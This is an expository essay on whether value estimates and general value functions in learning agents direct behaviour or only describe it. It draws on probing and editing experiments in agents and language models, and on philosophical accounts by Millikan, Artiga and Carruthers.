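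A researcher adds a probe to the network, and the rest of the network may not use the information the probe reads. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this in a language model instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. They split the model's activity into thousands of features, then ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with a truth probe and once by how strongly they affected the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

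Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the edits had not simply broken it. The gap was narrower on held-out statements, at 12% against 8.5%.

A probe can also miss information that the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. In their middle layers, some activity influenced the models' count even though a probe could read the count from it only poorly. In the final layers, a probe could easily read the count from activity that no longer influenced the models' count.

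Neuroscientists face the same problem when they look for action values in the brain. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated a learner that had no action values. It stored one number, its preference between two actions, and adjusted it with REINFORCE. The simulated neurons represented only the probability of choosing the first action. The researchers then used the standard method of fitting a Q-learning model to the learner's choices and looking for neurons whose activity correlated with exactly one of the fitted action values. This method classified 38% of the neurons as representing an action value, compared with 9.5% expected by chance.

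This happened because the choice probability rises with one action's fitted value and falls with the other's. The neurons were noisy, so often only one of the two correlations was strong enough to count. Separately, slow drift led 42% of simulated neurons to pass even though their activity wandered randomly and was unrelated to the task.

In real recordings from the basal ganglia, comparing neural activity with action values from other sessions cut the share of apparent action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%. Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) later defended the view that neurons do represent action values in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*.

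### Changing the estimate or its consumer

A better test is to change the estimate, leave everything else alone and watch what the agent does. With a linear probe, the smallest edit that moves the reading from $v$ to $v^*$ is

$$h' = h + \frac{v^* - v}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

For example, if $h = (1, 2)$, $w = (1, 1)$ and $b = 0$, the reading is 3. To raise it to 5, the researcher adds 1 to each activation. The researcher also makes a random edit of the same size as a control, because any disturbance might change what the agent does.

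Changing an agent's observations, rather than its value estimates, can't show that the estimates affect its actions, because the policy also receives the altered observations. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, slightly altered the states that an agent had observed and recorded how its value estimates changed. They found that the estimates depended on food and water in a way that varied with the agent's needs, which is evidence about what the estimates represent.

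The other test keeps the estimate fixed and disconnects, reverses or replaces whatever seems to use it. At the junction described earlier, replacing the maximiser with a minimiser made the robot turn right instead of left, although the table of values stayed the same.

### Three agents at a junction

Suppose a Q-learning robot estimates that going left is worth 2 and going right is worth 1, so it normally goes left. If an experimenter raises the estimate for going right to 3, the robot goes right on its next choice. If the experimenter resets that estimate to 1 and makes the robot choose the action with the lowest value, it also goes right. A greedy robot that is still learning would eventually undo the first edit, because the return from going right would keep falling short of 3.

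An actor-critic agent has a policy, called the actor, and a value estimate used to train it, called the critic. Suppose the actor is at a junction and its preference for going left is $x = 0$, so it goes left with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$, or 50%. It goes left, receives no reward and reaches a state with an estimated value of 4. The junction's estimated value is 1, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.5$. The temporal-difference error is therefore $0 + 0.5 \times 4 - 1 = 1$.

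The actor uses this error to adjust its preference:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\delta\,(1 - p_{\text{left}})$$

With a step size of 0.4, $x$ rises to 0.2 and the robot now goes left 55% of the time. If an experimenter had first changed the critic's estimate from 4 to 0, the error would have been −1 and the robot would now go left 45% of the time.

Once training ends, the actor chooses from $x$ alone. If the actor and critic share no features, the experimenter can set the critic's estimates to anything, or delete the critic, without changing the robot's behavior. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) relies on this separation. It trains the agent in several environments, gives only the critic the identity of the current one, and discards the critic at deployment.

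The third robot has a GVF that predicts light for each turn, but no part of the robot uses these predictions to choose actions. Raising the prediction for "right" therefore changes only the robot's log, and there is no link to action selection to disconnect.

| Agent | Effect of changing the estimate | Effect of disconnecting the consumer |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The next choice can change | The agent needs another way to choose |
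| Actor-critic during training | The policy gradually changes | The critic stops shaping the policy |
| Actor-critic after training | None | None |
| Unused GVF | None | There is no consumer |

Testing only the finished agents would not distinguish the critic from the unused GVF. But the critic's estimates had shaped the actor's policy, and they may also have affected where the agent went while learning. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the critic's influence on policy updates leads the agent to collect data useful for the critic's own learning. The tests therefore need to cover training as well as the finished network.

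### Values for learning but not for acting

The actor-critic robot keeps its value estimates between decisions, whereas a REINFORCE agent discards each return after using it to adjust the policy. Fox and Loewenstein call such short-lived values "volatile".

A REINFORCE agent can't generally replace the return with the immediate reward. In the five-cell world, moving down from cell 2 brings no reward until the following move, so a rule that used only immediate reward would give the first move no credit. The agent can make the replacement when each choice leads straight to its reward and has no later consequences. Many laboratory experiments have this structure, which Fox and Loewenstein suggest may have made value look less necessary than it is.

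They also point out that the reverse holds for value-based methods, where the policy is the volatile part. A Q-learning agent computes a policy from its values whenever it needs to act, so it doesn't have to store one.

A network trained with REINFORCE might contain no value estimate to edit, even though returns determined everything it learned. An editing test on the finished network would correctly show that no value estimate controlled its actions, but would not show how it came to act that way.

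### When an edit reaches the policy by another route

The tests assume that an experimenter can change an estimate without changing anything else. This is often false in deep networks, because the policy and value heads often share their early layers, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. An edit to those layers can affect the policy even if the policy never uses the estimate.

Suppose two shared features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, both equal 1. One head predicts light as $f_1 + f_2$, which gives 2. The policy head's preference for going left is $2f_1 - 2$, which gives 0. An experimenter can raise the light prediction to 4 in several ways:

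| Edit | Light prediction | Chance of going left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 50% |
| Add 1 to both features | 4 | 88% |
| Add 2 to $f_1$ | 4 | 98% |
| Add 2 to $f_2$ | 4 | 50% |
| Overwrite the prediction itself | 4 | 50% |

The policy depends only on $f_1$. If it had used the light prediction, all four edits would have had the same effect. The edit in the second row, which the formula for a linear probe would give, wrongly makes the prediction appear to influence the robot strongly.

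The cleanest solution is to overwrite the prediction at its own output. This is impossible when the network has no separate output for the prediction and the researcher can only read it with a probe. In that case, it helps to try several edits that change the probe's reading by the same amount, though some may push the network into a state it would never reach by itself.

### A puzzle-solving agent and its own future moves

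Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. They trained probes to read two predictions for every square on the board: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never".

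These predictions could be written as GVFs. For the prediction of whether the next push off a square will be to the left, the cumulant is 1 when a box moves left off that square and 0 otherwise. The continuation factor is 1 until a box leaves the square in any direction, and then 0. The target policy is the agent's own.

Probes that read the agent's activity did much better than probes that received only the board. This suggests that the agent, not the probes, had computed the predictions.

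Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the agent's activity for squares on the short route, and also added a direction vector that pointed the agent onto the long route. They counted a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

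| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely between random probes. But the trained vectors did far better in most comparisons. They also produced a particular route, which is harder to explain as general damage.

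This is strong evidence that a prediction can steer an agent without being an estimate of reward. But these predictions are about the agent's own future moves, so they also work as a plan. The experiment doesn't show that a prediction of light or motor current would have a similar effect.

### Value-like features in language models

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B a simple task in which it learned from rewards described in its prompt. They found a feature that had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error of a Q-learning model. Setting this feature to zero made Llama's choices worse and less like a Q-learner's. Removing a feature with almost no such correlation did not make its choices less like a Q-learner's.

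In another task, which had no rewards, Llama had to predict the next step of a random walk between connected points. It was right 24.3% of the time, which is near the ceiling because most points had about four neighbours. Removing a feature that tracked errors in a successor representation reduced its accuracy to 18.9%. This experiment is close to a test of a GVF with a cumulant other than reward. But because Llama only had to predict, the result shows that the feature helped it predict, not that it used a prediction to make a further choice.

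In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe with temporal-difference learning to estimate the value of a partly finished answer, meaning the chance that the model would get the question right. They identified the 1% of neurons that mattered most to the probe, then set these neurons to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, averaged over separate edits to four layers.

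| Neurons set to zero (1% of one layer) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons chosen by a next-token probe | 76.4% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 65.8% |

The damage was fairly specific. In the layer where Xu and colleagues compared several tasks, mathematics scores fell by about 40 percentage points, while scores on two tests of factual recall changed by less than four points.

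They describe this as preliminary evidence, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations and matter for other reasons. Setting neurons to zero also tests whether the model depends on them, not whether the value they carry steers its reasoning. A more direct test would raise the apparent value of one line of reasoning and check whether the model becomes more likely to choose it.

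In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues trained another probe to estimate how much each new paragraph had changed the chance of success, and they added a search program that used these estimates. Each model wrote four versions of each paragraph, and the program kept the one with the highest score. Average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the program chose at random. The probe's estimates therefore influenced the final answers, whether or not the models used the same information when working alone.

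Experiments that push a value-like feature up or down have generally found weaker effects:

- In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers pushed models along a direction associated with the payoff from each action. This shifted their preferences weakly and selectively. Random pushes of the same size had almost no effect in the two Qwen models.
- *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reports a modest effect from a direction that separated pleasure from pain, with almost none at small doses. Pushing directly towards one of the possible outputs had a large effect, which confirmed that the method could work.
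- *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes weak control over the size of a model's bets. The researchers also asked the model to classify each scenario, to check whether the same kind of edit could change a simpler judgement.
- In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe could predict how firmly a model had settled on an action, with a correlation of 0.77. Yet targeted and random edits each produced the intended action in only 3.6% of cases.

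The last result does not show that the model ignores the signal, because the researchers edited only certain layers and directions. They also knew of no direction that reliably steers this model, so they could not confirm that their method could detect an effect.

### Time remaining in a robot's task

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an ordinary non-reward prediction. It studies $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. A linear probe on an early layer decoded the fraction of the task remaining, explaining 95% of the variance. Apart from the division by the task's total length, this fraction resembles the GVF for the number of moves left in a game.

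The researchers then edited the activity at that layer to move the reading ahead by 20% of the task. If the model used this signal, its actions should have moved closer to those in the later part of a demonstration, but they did not.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because probes on the later layers gave the same readings as before the edit, so the edit had disappeared almost immediately. Those layers could still have been using their own information about progress. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one direction, one layer and one size of edit.

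The probe was still useful. When it indicated that progress had stalled, a separate program could flag that the robot was in an unfamiliar situation. As with the search program for mathematics, researchers had found a new use for the information but had not shown that the network already used it.

None of these studies isolates a non-reward prediction about the outside world and tests whether it steers an agent's choices. A good experiment would train a GVF to make such a prediction alongside a policy, then overwrite the prediction without changing the features the GVF and policy share. It would then connect the same prediction to the policy and overwrite it again.

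### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Studying what the agent does, without looking inside the network, may not show whether a value estimate steers it. Fox and Loewenstein note that value-based and policy-gradient methods generally arrive at the same optimal policy. In the five-cell world, an agent that compared action values in every cell would make the same moves as one that stored only the rule "always go down".

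Watching them choose at random doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose an agent with action values $Q_L$ and $Q_R$ goes left with probability

$$p_{\text{left}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(Q_L-Q_R)}}$$

An agent that chooses by softmax goes left 73% of the time if its values are 2 for "left" and 1 for "right". It would do the same with values of 102 and 101, or with only a single stored preference of 1 for "left". Its choices therefore reveal only the difference between the two values, and not whether it stores the values at all. If an experimenter could change the first agent's value for "right" from 1 to 3, that agent would go left only 27% of the time. The agent with a single preference has no separate value for "right" to edit.

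Watching the agents learn gives more information, but Fox and Loewenstein point out that even the course of learning can sometimes be the same in the two families. Such a match allowed Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein to fit action values to a learner that had none.

Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that an agent can plan at several levels without having a matching hierarchy inside it. They add that a component's position in a network doesn't necessarily reveal its function, so neither an agent's behavior nor its design is enough to show what its components do.

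In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) make the point about people and animals with an example from the economist Milton Friedman. An expert billiards player can make shots as if they had worked out the geometry without having done so. Similarly, someone can choose as if they had compared values on a single scale while following a simpler rule.

Behaviour can still rule out some explanations. If someone consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then no fixed set of values for the three options can explain their choices.

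## Philosophical accounts of what makes a representation directive

Editing an estimate, or disconnecting its consumer, can show whether an agent uses the estimate to choose its actions. These tests can't show whether this use turns a description into a directive, because that depends on what a directive is. On Millikan's influential account, it depends on what the representation is for, which may differ from how it is currently used.

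### Proper functions

Millikan explains how representations can be wrong by treating error as a kind of malfunction. The proper function of a type of thing is what past members of that type did that explains why the type keeps being reproduced. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their proper function, because it explains why animals have hearts.

A thing can have a function that it rarely performs. People blink whenever something comes close to their eyes, and most of these blinks keep nothing out. Blinking still has a protective function because it has kept things out often enough to be worth having.

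New things can have functions too. A chameleon's skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has had before, but the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching the skin to its surroundings. Millikan says that a belief nobody has held before, such as the belief that persimmons cure mumps, can have a function in the same way. This matters for learning agents because almost every estimate they make is new.

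On this account, a representation is directive if it has a proper function of guiding its consumer to bring about what it represents. Desires are directive because the systems that produce and use them have survived partly by leading animals to get what they want. Most desires may go unsatisfied, and some, like the desire to square the circle, can never be satisfied.

A descriptive representation, by contrast, is true under the condition that must hold for its consumer to do its job in the normal way. For example, the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help someone stay dry or work out whether Susan has returned it, and both jobs depend on the umbrella being in the closet.

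### The hen's food call

When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks come to eat. The call's function is to bring them to the food, so it directs them to come and eat. The call can get them fed only if there is food where the hen is, so it also describes food as being there. Millikan calls it a pushmi-pullyu representation because it both describes and directs.

A chick that relied on beliefs and desires would have to form a belief about where the food was, retrieve its desire to eat, infer that it should go there, and then go. Beliefs and desires are useful to an animal only if it can combine them, but a chick can respond to the call without any such inference. Millikan therefore considers pushmi-pullyu representations more primitive than beliefs and desires, and regards storing information that has no immediate use as an advanced ability.

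The Critterbot stored thousands of predictions it had no use for, although its behaviour was much simpler than a chick's. This means that purely descriptive representations need not develop late in machines. It isn't a counterexample to an account of evolution, because engineers supplied the computer and the predictions didn't have to be useful enough to justify the computing resources they used.

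Successor features fairly closely resemble a belief joined to a desire, because until the agent acts, it keeps its predictions separate from the weights it gives them. An ordinary action value already combines the two into one number.

Millikan says human intentions are probably pushmi-pullyu representations as well. They guide what people do and let people plan around what they will do. The Sokoban agent's predictions about its own next moves fit this description well, since they also worked as a plan.

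### Unused predictions, fixed responses and greedy choice

If a GVF predicts light but has no effect on what the robot does, its prediction isn't directive on Millikan's account, because no part of the robot has the function of making the light reach the predicted level.

A prediction with a fixed response is closer to the hen's call. If a robot turns away whenever it predicts a collision, turning helps only if a collision is near, and engineers connected the prediction to the motors so that the robot would turn. In Frost Hollow, the token that warned of the wind seemed a better candidate for both describing and directing than the countdown behind it. Millikan's treatment of honeybees makes that difference smaller. Some evidence suggests that a bee watching a dance marks the nectar on an inner map. If bees use such a mark only to fly to the nectar, Millikan counts the mark as a pushmi-pullyu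 representation, and the dance too, because the dance's immediate job is to produce the mark.

By the same reasoning, a countdown would both describe and direct if it were used only to switch on the token. If someone also displayed it on a screen and used it to plan a coffee break, it would become more like a belief, even though its numbers would be the same.

Greedy choice is harder to classify. Suppose an agent estimates that going left is worth 2 and going right is worth 1. The 2 describes the return from going left, and learning corrects it if it is wrong. Any directive content it had would be something like "go left", but it can't have that content alone, because the agent would go right if going right were worth 3. The whole table of values is therefore a better candidate for a pushmi-pullyu representation than any single entry.

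Ward sets a stricter test, in which a state that shapes behaviour counts as a directive representation only if it can bring about an outcome through different behaviours. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex might pass because it can lead to grasping with different finger movements for different objects. A nerve cell that can only make one muscle contract is a "trigger", and so is a collision prediction that always produces the same turn.

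The value function that drove the Critterbot to the lamp does better on this test, because it could select whatever wheel movements the robot's position required. Ward also requires that fine changes in the state make fine changes in the outcome, which is difficult for a single action value to satisfy. If "left" has a value of 2 and "right" has a value of 1, raising "left" to 2.1 doesn't affect the choice, while raising "right" to 2.1 reverses it.

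Philosophers who model representations as signals between a sender and a receiver often take the opposite view, that a signal is more directive when the receiver always responds to it in the same way. They would count the fixed turn as a clear directive. Ward replies that they assume the signal is a representation and ask only what kind it is. Both sides judge whether a state is directive by how it is connected to behaviour, not by its mathematical form.

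### The argument in steps

The experiments with GVFs suggest an argument for the claim under test. The version below is a reconstruction, since Sutton and colleagues did not make this argument. Philosophical work on GVFs has been about other topics. Kearney and Oxton wrote about meaning, and *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* is about justification and truth.

1. A GVF can have the same form as an ordinary action value. Reward is just one of the cumulants a designer can choose.
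2. An agent can learn accurate GVFs, including ones about getting as much of a cumulant as possible, while nothing uses them to choose its actions or to train the policy that does.
3. These unused estimates describe, because they can be right or wrong, but they don't direct.
4. So the form of an action value is not enough to make an estimate directive.
5. If a mechanism starts using such an estimate to choose actions, the estimate directs the agent, even if its numbers stay the same. The mechanism determines whether the agent seeks or avoids what the estimate predicts.
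6. So an action value gets its directive force from its use, and this is also true when the cumulant is reward.

The Critterbot experiments are good evidence for premise 2 and for the change in behaviour in premise 5. Premise 3 is more philosophical. It depends on the assumptions that an estimate can have content without being used and that an unused estimate can't have a directive function.

The last step also doesn't strictly follow from the premises, because form can matter even if use is necessary. A key opens a door only when someone turns it, but its shape matters too, since turning a spoon in the lock would not open the door.

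### A consumer attached by accident

If a wiring fault sent a robot's light predictions to its motors instead of to a log file, and the robot began to turn towards the highest prediction, the predictions would determine where it went. On Millikan's account, they would still not have the proper function of guiding it. Jacob (2015), in *Millikan’s Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency*, explains that this kind of function is an effect that accounts for the continued reproduction of past examples of a trait. The fault would have happened only once, and nobody would have built or copied the robot because its predictions guided it.

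A value function might also be directive without being in use, which is a problem for the claim. The Critterbot's control demons had the task of maximising a sensor before any of them controlled the robot. If the laboratory had scrapped the robot before the first test, the demons' value functions might still have had a directive function, like a desire that is never satisfied. Present use would then be neither sufficient nor necessary for direction.

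To say that an estimate "directs" behaviour can mean either that it does steer behaviour or that it is supposed to. The faulty robot's predictions direct it in the first sense. An editing experiment would detect this, and someone who only wanted to predict where the robot would go could ignore its history. Millikan's theory is about the second sense, which depends on history. The accidental connection could acquire the function of steering the robot fairly quickly if the robot kept it because reaching the light earned reward, since learning would then give the connection a short history of its own.

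To account for the unused control demon, the claim should count the use that an estimate exists to serve as well as its current use. An estimate can have a directive function before anything uses it, if designers made it to guide an agent or if similar estimates survived because they guided agents well. However, the function then comes from past or intended use. The laboratory could have trained the same value function to forecast the movements of some other, light-seeking robot, and it would have had no function of directing the robot that learned it.

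### Whether an unused estimate describes anything

Millikan holds that "there is no such thing as content without mood or attitude" and that a representation's content depends on its function. A value estimate that nothing uses would therefore seem to have no content, so it would neither describe nor direct.

A GVF's question functions and the world together determine the correct value, whether or not anyone uses the estimate. But this doesn't explain why a particular number in a robot's memory is about that value. Suppose an engineer accidentally swaps the cables of a light sensor and a heat sensor. Heat readings will then correct the demon labelled "light", so it seems right to say that it learns to predict heat, even if nothing acts on its predictions.

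In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga describes theories that need no consumer, because a state's content depends on what the mechanism that produces it is supposed to detect. A demon's learning rule is supposed to produce accurate predictions of its cumulant, so those predictions could have descriptive content even if nothing used them. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, proposes another alternative to consumer-based theories, a framework for the representations in predictive theories of cognition.

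People who want to keep the consumer can also answer that the learning rule is one. In the earlier example of temporal-difference learning, an estimate of 4 for the next state raised the current estimate from 2 to 2.1. If the correct value of the next state had been 1, the current estimate should have fallen to 1.95, so the inaccurate estimate would have moved it in the wrong direction. The learning rule works properly only if its input estimates are accurate, which is the kind of dependence Millikan requires for a description.

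A sceptic could object that this consumer only produces more estimates, so the whole system may have no function. In the Critterbot it did have one, because the researchers chose the learning rules to produce accurate predictions. In an animal, the machinery for making predictions would probably not have lasted if none of them had ever affected behaviour. But not every prediction has to be used, just as most blinks don't have to keep anything out of the eye. A rat's prediction that one sound will follow another could have content before either sound is linked to food.

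### Whether every representation directs

Artiga raises a different problem, that Millikan's theory may make every representation both descriptive and directive. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers take cover. Taking cover has helped them only when danger was near, so the slap describes danger. But this reasoning works only if the slap is supposed to have some effect on the beavers that hear it. If that is enough for directive content, the slap also directs them to take cover.

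By the same reasoning, every representation whose content depends on a consumer would necessarily have both descriptive and directive content. Artiga thinks supporters of the theory should find this hard to accept, since many of them believe that some human thoughts purely describe and others purely direct. This conclusion would also undermine a main reason for believing in pushmi-pullyu representations, which was that they might explain how separate descriptions and directives evolved.

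One reply is to restrict directive content to representations with a tight link to a particular behaviour. Artiga imagines beavers that might hide, run away, attack, guard the burrow, or stop and think in response to the slap. The slap would still describe danger, because all these responses helped only when there was danger. But saying this requires specifying which responses count, and the slap is then supposed to produce one of them.

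Millikan thinks this argument misunderstands her theory. Her definition of a directive is narrower than the argument suggests, since a directive must have the function of guiding its consumer to bring about what it represents. The belief about the umbrella contributes to many actions, but the person's desires set the goals of those actions. A belief can therefore have important effects without representing them as something to be done.

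The broader definition would require so little that even an estimate used in temporal-difference learning could meet it. The next estimate of 4 is supposed to make the learning rule raise the estimate before it. If this gave it directive content, the 4 would mean something like "raise the previous estimate". Even then, it would direct learning rather than the robot's movement. The claim under test is about directing actions, so it could still hold even if Artiga is right.

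Another defence is to keep pushmi-pullyu representations and, if necessary, give up Millikan's theory of content. They are meant to explain how simple organisms fit their behaviour to their surroundings without inference, and this explanation doesn't depend on one theory of where content comes from. If Millikan's theory makes every representation pushmi-pullyu, the theory may need to change.

This defence works less well for human thought and language, where inference is common. It also makes pushmi-pullyu representations look like borderline representations, because they do so little. Among artificial agents, it would fit a robot that makes a fixed turn when a prediction crosses a threshold better than one that weighs several predictions before acting.

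### Numbers attached to actions

The form of an action value could still contribute to direction, as the shape of a key contributes to opening a door. The robot at the junction could compare its two values directly, but with values only for places it would also have needed to know where each turn led. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, give a rule for choosing that includes such a model. Written out as an average over possible next states, it is:

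$$a_t = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s_t,a)\,V(s')$$

Here the reward is assigned to the state, and $P$ is the model's probability that action $a$ leads to state $s'$. An agent with action values doesn't need the model, but it must store more numbers. In an example from *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with ten states and eight actions in each, it needs 80 values instead of 10.

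Millikan's discussion of affordances strengthens this objection. An animal that perceives a gap also perceives a way through it. Millikan argues that representing a possible action is directive because the representation serves a function only when the animal acts on it. A table of action values looks like a list of possible actions with a score for each, which raises the question of why an agent would have one if it were never going to choose between the actions.

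People can estimate the value of each available action for reasons other than choosing one. A sports commentator might estimate how well each shot available to a player would turn out, without having a shot to play. Tables of such estimates probably exist mostly to help agents choose, but that is a fact about how agents use them.

A representation that works well for estimating value won't necessarily work well for choosing actions, either. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) compares two ways of describing a subgoal to the policy that has to reach it, one learned by training a value function and the other by training the policy itself. The policy did significantly better with the second, even though both versions received perfect subgoals from an oracle. The value estimates were reliable in further checks, so poor estimates did not explain the gap.

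For example, from the middle of a corridor, a goal three steps to the left has the same value as a goal three steps to the right. A description that only has to support the value estimate can treat them as the same goal, although they require opposite moves. Separate values for each action would distinguish them. The form of an estimate therefore affects what it can be used for, even if it doesn't determine whether anything uses it or whether the agent seeks high or low values.

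### Value as a description of how good things are

It's also possible that a value estimate only describes, even when an agent uses it to choose. *On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) defends a similar view, evaluativism, about valence, the pleasant or unpleasant side of feelings such as hunger, pain and joy. Evaluativists believe that valence represents how good or bad something is, while imperativists believe that it is a command about the experience itself, roughly "more of this!" or "less of this!".

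Imperativism has a simple explanation of why pain motivates people, since a command already calls for action. Carruthers replies that valence can motivate people indirectly, by informing their choices. Someone imagines several options, has a good or bad feeling about each, and usually picks the one that feels best. This choice produces an intention, which leads to action.

Learning works in a similar way. Someone who enjoys an apple even more than they expected to raises the value they attach to apples. Carruthers argues that valence plays these roles because it carries information about what is good or bad for the animal. On leading theories of content, this means valence represents value. An imperativist would then have to say that valence is a pushmi-pullyu representation, both a description of value and a command. Carruthers sees no need for the command, because value alone can explain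 both the learning and the choice.

Imperativists have looked for feelings that don't fit the view that feelings represent things as good or bad. For example, a depressed person may feel bad without judging anything in particular to be bad. Carruthers answers that the whole world can seem flat to such a person, and this flatness can itself seem bad. Imperativism has trouble with other cases, such as a gruesome accident that people can't help looking at. If the unpleasant feeling were a command for less of the experience, it should make them look away. A representation of something bad could attract their attention, because bad things are often important to know about.

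Carruthers also argues that the brain networks for valence are largely separate from those that initiate action. This argument is less secure than the others because the evidence for it gives an important role to the orbitofrontal cortex, and Hayden and Niv dispute that the brain represents economic values there or anywhere else.

Some parts of an emotion direct behaviour. Carruthers accepts that seeing a bear can automatically produce an urge to run or freeze. But the urge and the unpleasant feeling are separate results of the same appraisal. An engineer could build a robot in a similar way, with one prediction that triggers a fixed escape and a separate value estimate that informs its other choices.

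Evaluativism suggests that, for a greedy agent, an action value of 2 describes the reward to come, and the rule that picks the highest value directs the action. This strengthens the first half of the claim under test, because the estimate would still be a description even after the agent used it. It also changes the second half, because use would add a directive mechanism without making the estimate itself directive.

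Experiments can't easily distinguish evaluativism from the view that use makes the table directive. On both views, editing the values or replacing the maximiser with a minimiser should change the agent's behaviour in the same way. But evaluativism seems simpler when the rule for choosing is separate from the values, since an engineer can replace the rule without changing the values. It's less convincing for the hen's call, where there may be no separate step that could use the same information differently.

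Rusanen and colleagues argue instead that representations in reinforcement learning are goal-directed, and that their success depends on maximising reward and not on describing the world correctly. This account fits the algorithm as a whole better than it fits the value estimates. If the correct values of two actions are 2 and 1, an agent that estimates 20 and 10 will make the same greedy choice as one with correct estimates, and collect the same reward. Temporal-difference learning will still correct both estimates, because they are inaccurate.

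### Reward as evidence

If a value estimate describes future reward, we still need to say what reward is. In an artificial agent, it is a number that the designer supplies, but people and animals have no designer. In the May 2026 talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx points out that standard reinforcement learning treats reward both as the signal that updates the agent's values and as what the agent tries to maximise.

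It is hard to find one thing in people that both drives learning and is what they try to achieve. Innate signals from food, sex and injury could drive learning. But if people were trying to maximise these signals, science and love would only be ways to get more of them, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. Acquired goals, such as proving a theorem or helping one's children flourish, are better candidates for what people try to achieve. But people seem to learn these goals, and learning already requires something to aim for.

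de Font-Reaulx therefore separates the two jobs. Reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, called basic value, which the mind estimates and tries to maximise. Vision is a useful comparison. Signals from the retina update someone's estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree's distance and not about the retina. Other evidence can also change an estimate of value. Someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, without tasting anything.

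Let $\theta$ be a hidden parameter that determines the basic value $u_\theta(s,a,s')$ of each step. The agent never observes $\theta$, but it receives a signal $o$ and can use it in temporal-difference learning as if it were reward. With a separate entry for each state and the usual conditions on learning, the estimates converge to the correct values if the signal is right on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[o_{t+1} \mid s,a,s'\right] = u_\theta(s,a,s')$$

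For example, suppose a snack has a basic value of 1 and nothing valuable follows it. If the signal is 0 or 2 equally often, the estimate settles at 1. But suppose basic value depends on healthy eating while the signal responds to sugar, and the snack always gives a signal of 3. The estimate then settles at 3. In standard reinforcement learning, that estimate would be correct because the reward was 3. On de Font-Reaulx's account, it is mistaken, and a button that produced the signal artificially would provide misleading evidence, as an optical illusion does.

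This proposal makes value estimates look even more like descriptions, since they can be wrong about value even when they predict the reward signal perfectly. But they are still tied to action, because de Font-Reaulx defines basic value as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. In one of the talk's examples, Kurt optimises for holiness, and this can explain Kurt's behaviour even if nothing is holy. An estimate with no role in motivation would not be an estimate of basic value in this sense, however accurate it was about something else.

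A GVF for light doesn't depend on motivation in this way, because its cumulant is a sensor reading whether or not light motivates the robot. It also has a clearer standard of accuracy, because an experimenter can compare its predictions with later readings. De Font-Reaulx, by contrast, leaves open whether anything in the world makes Kurt's estimates of value accurate.
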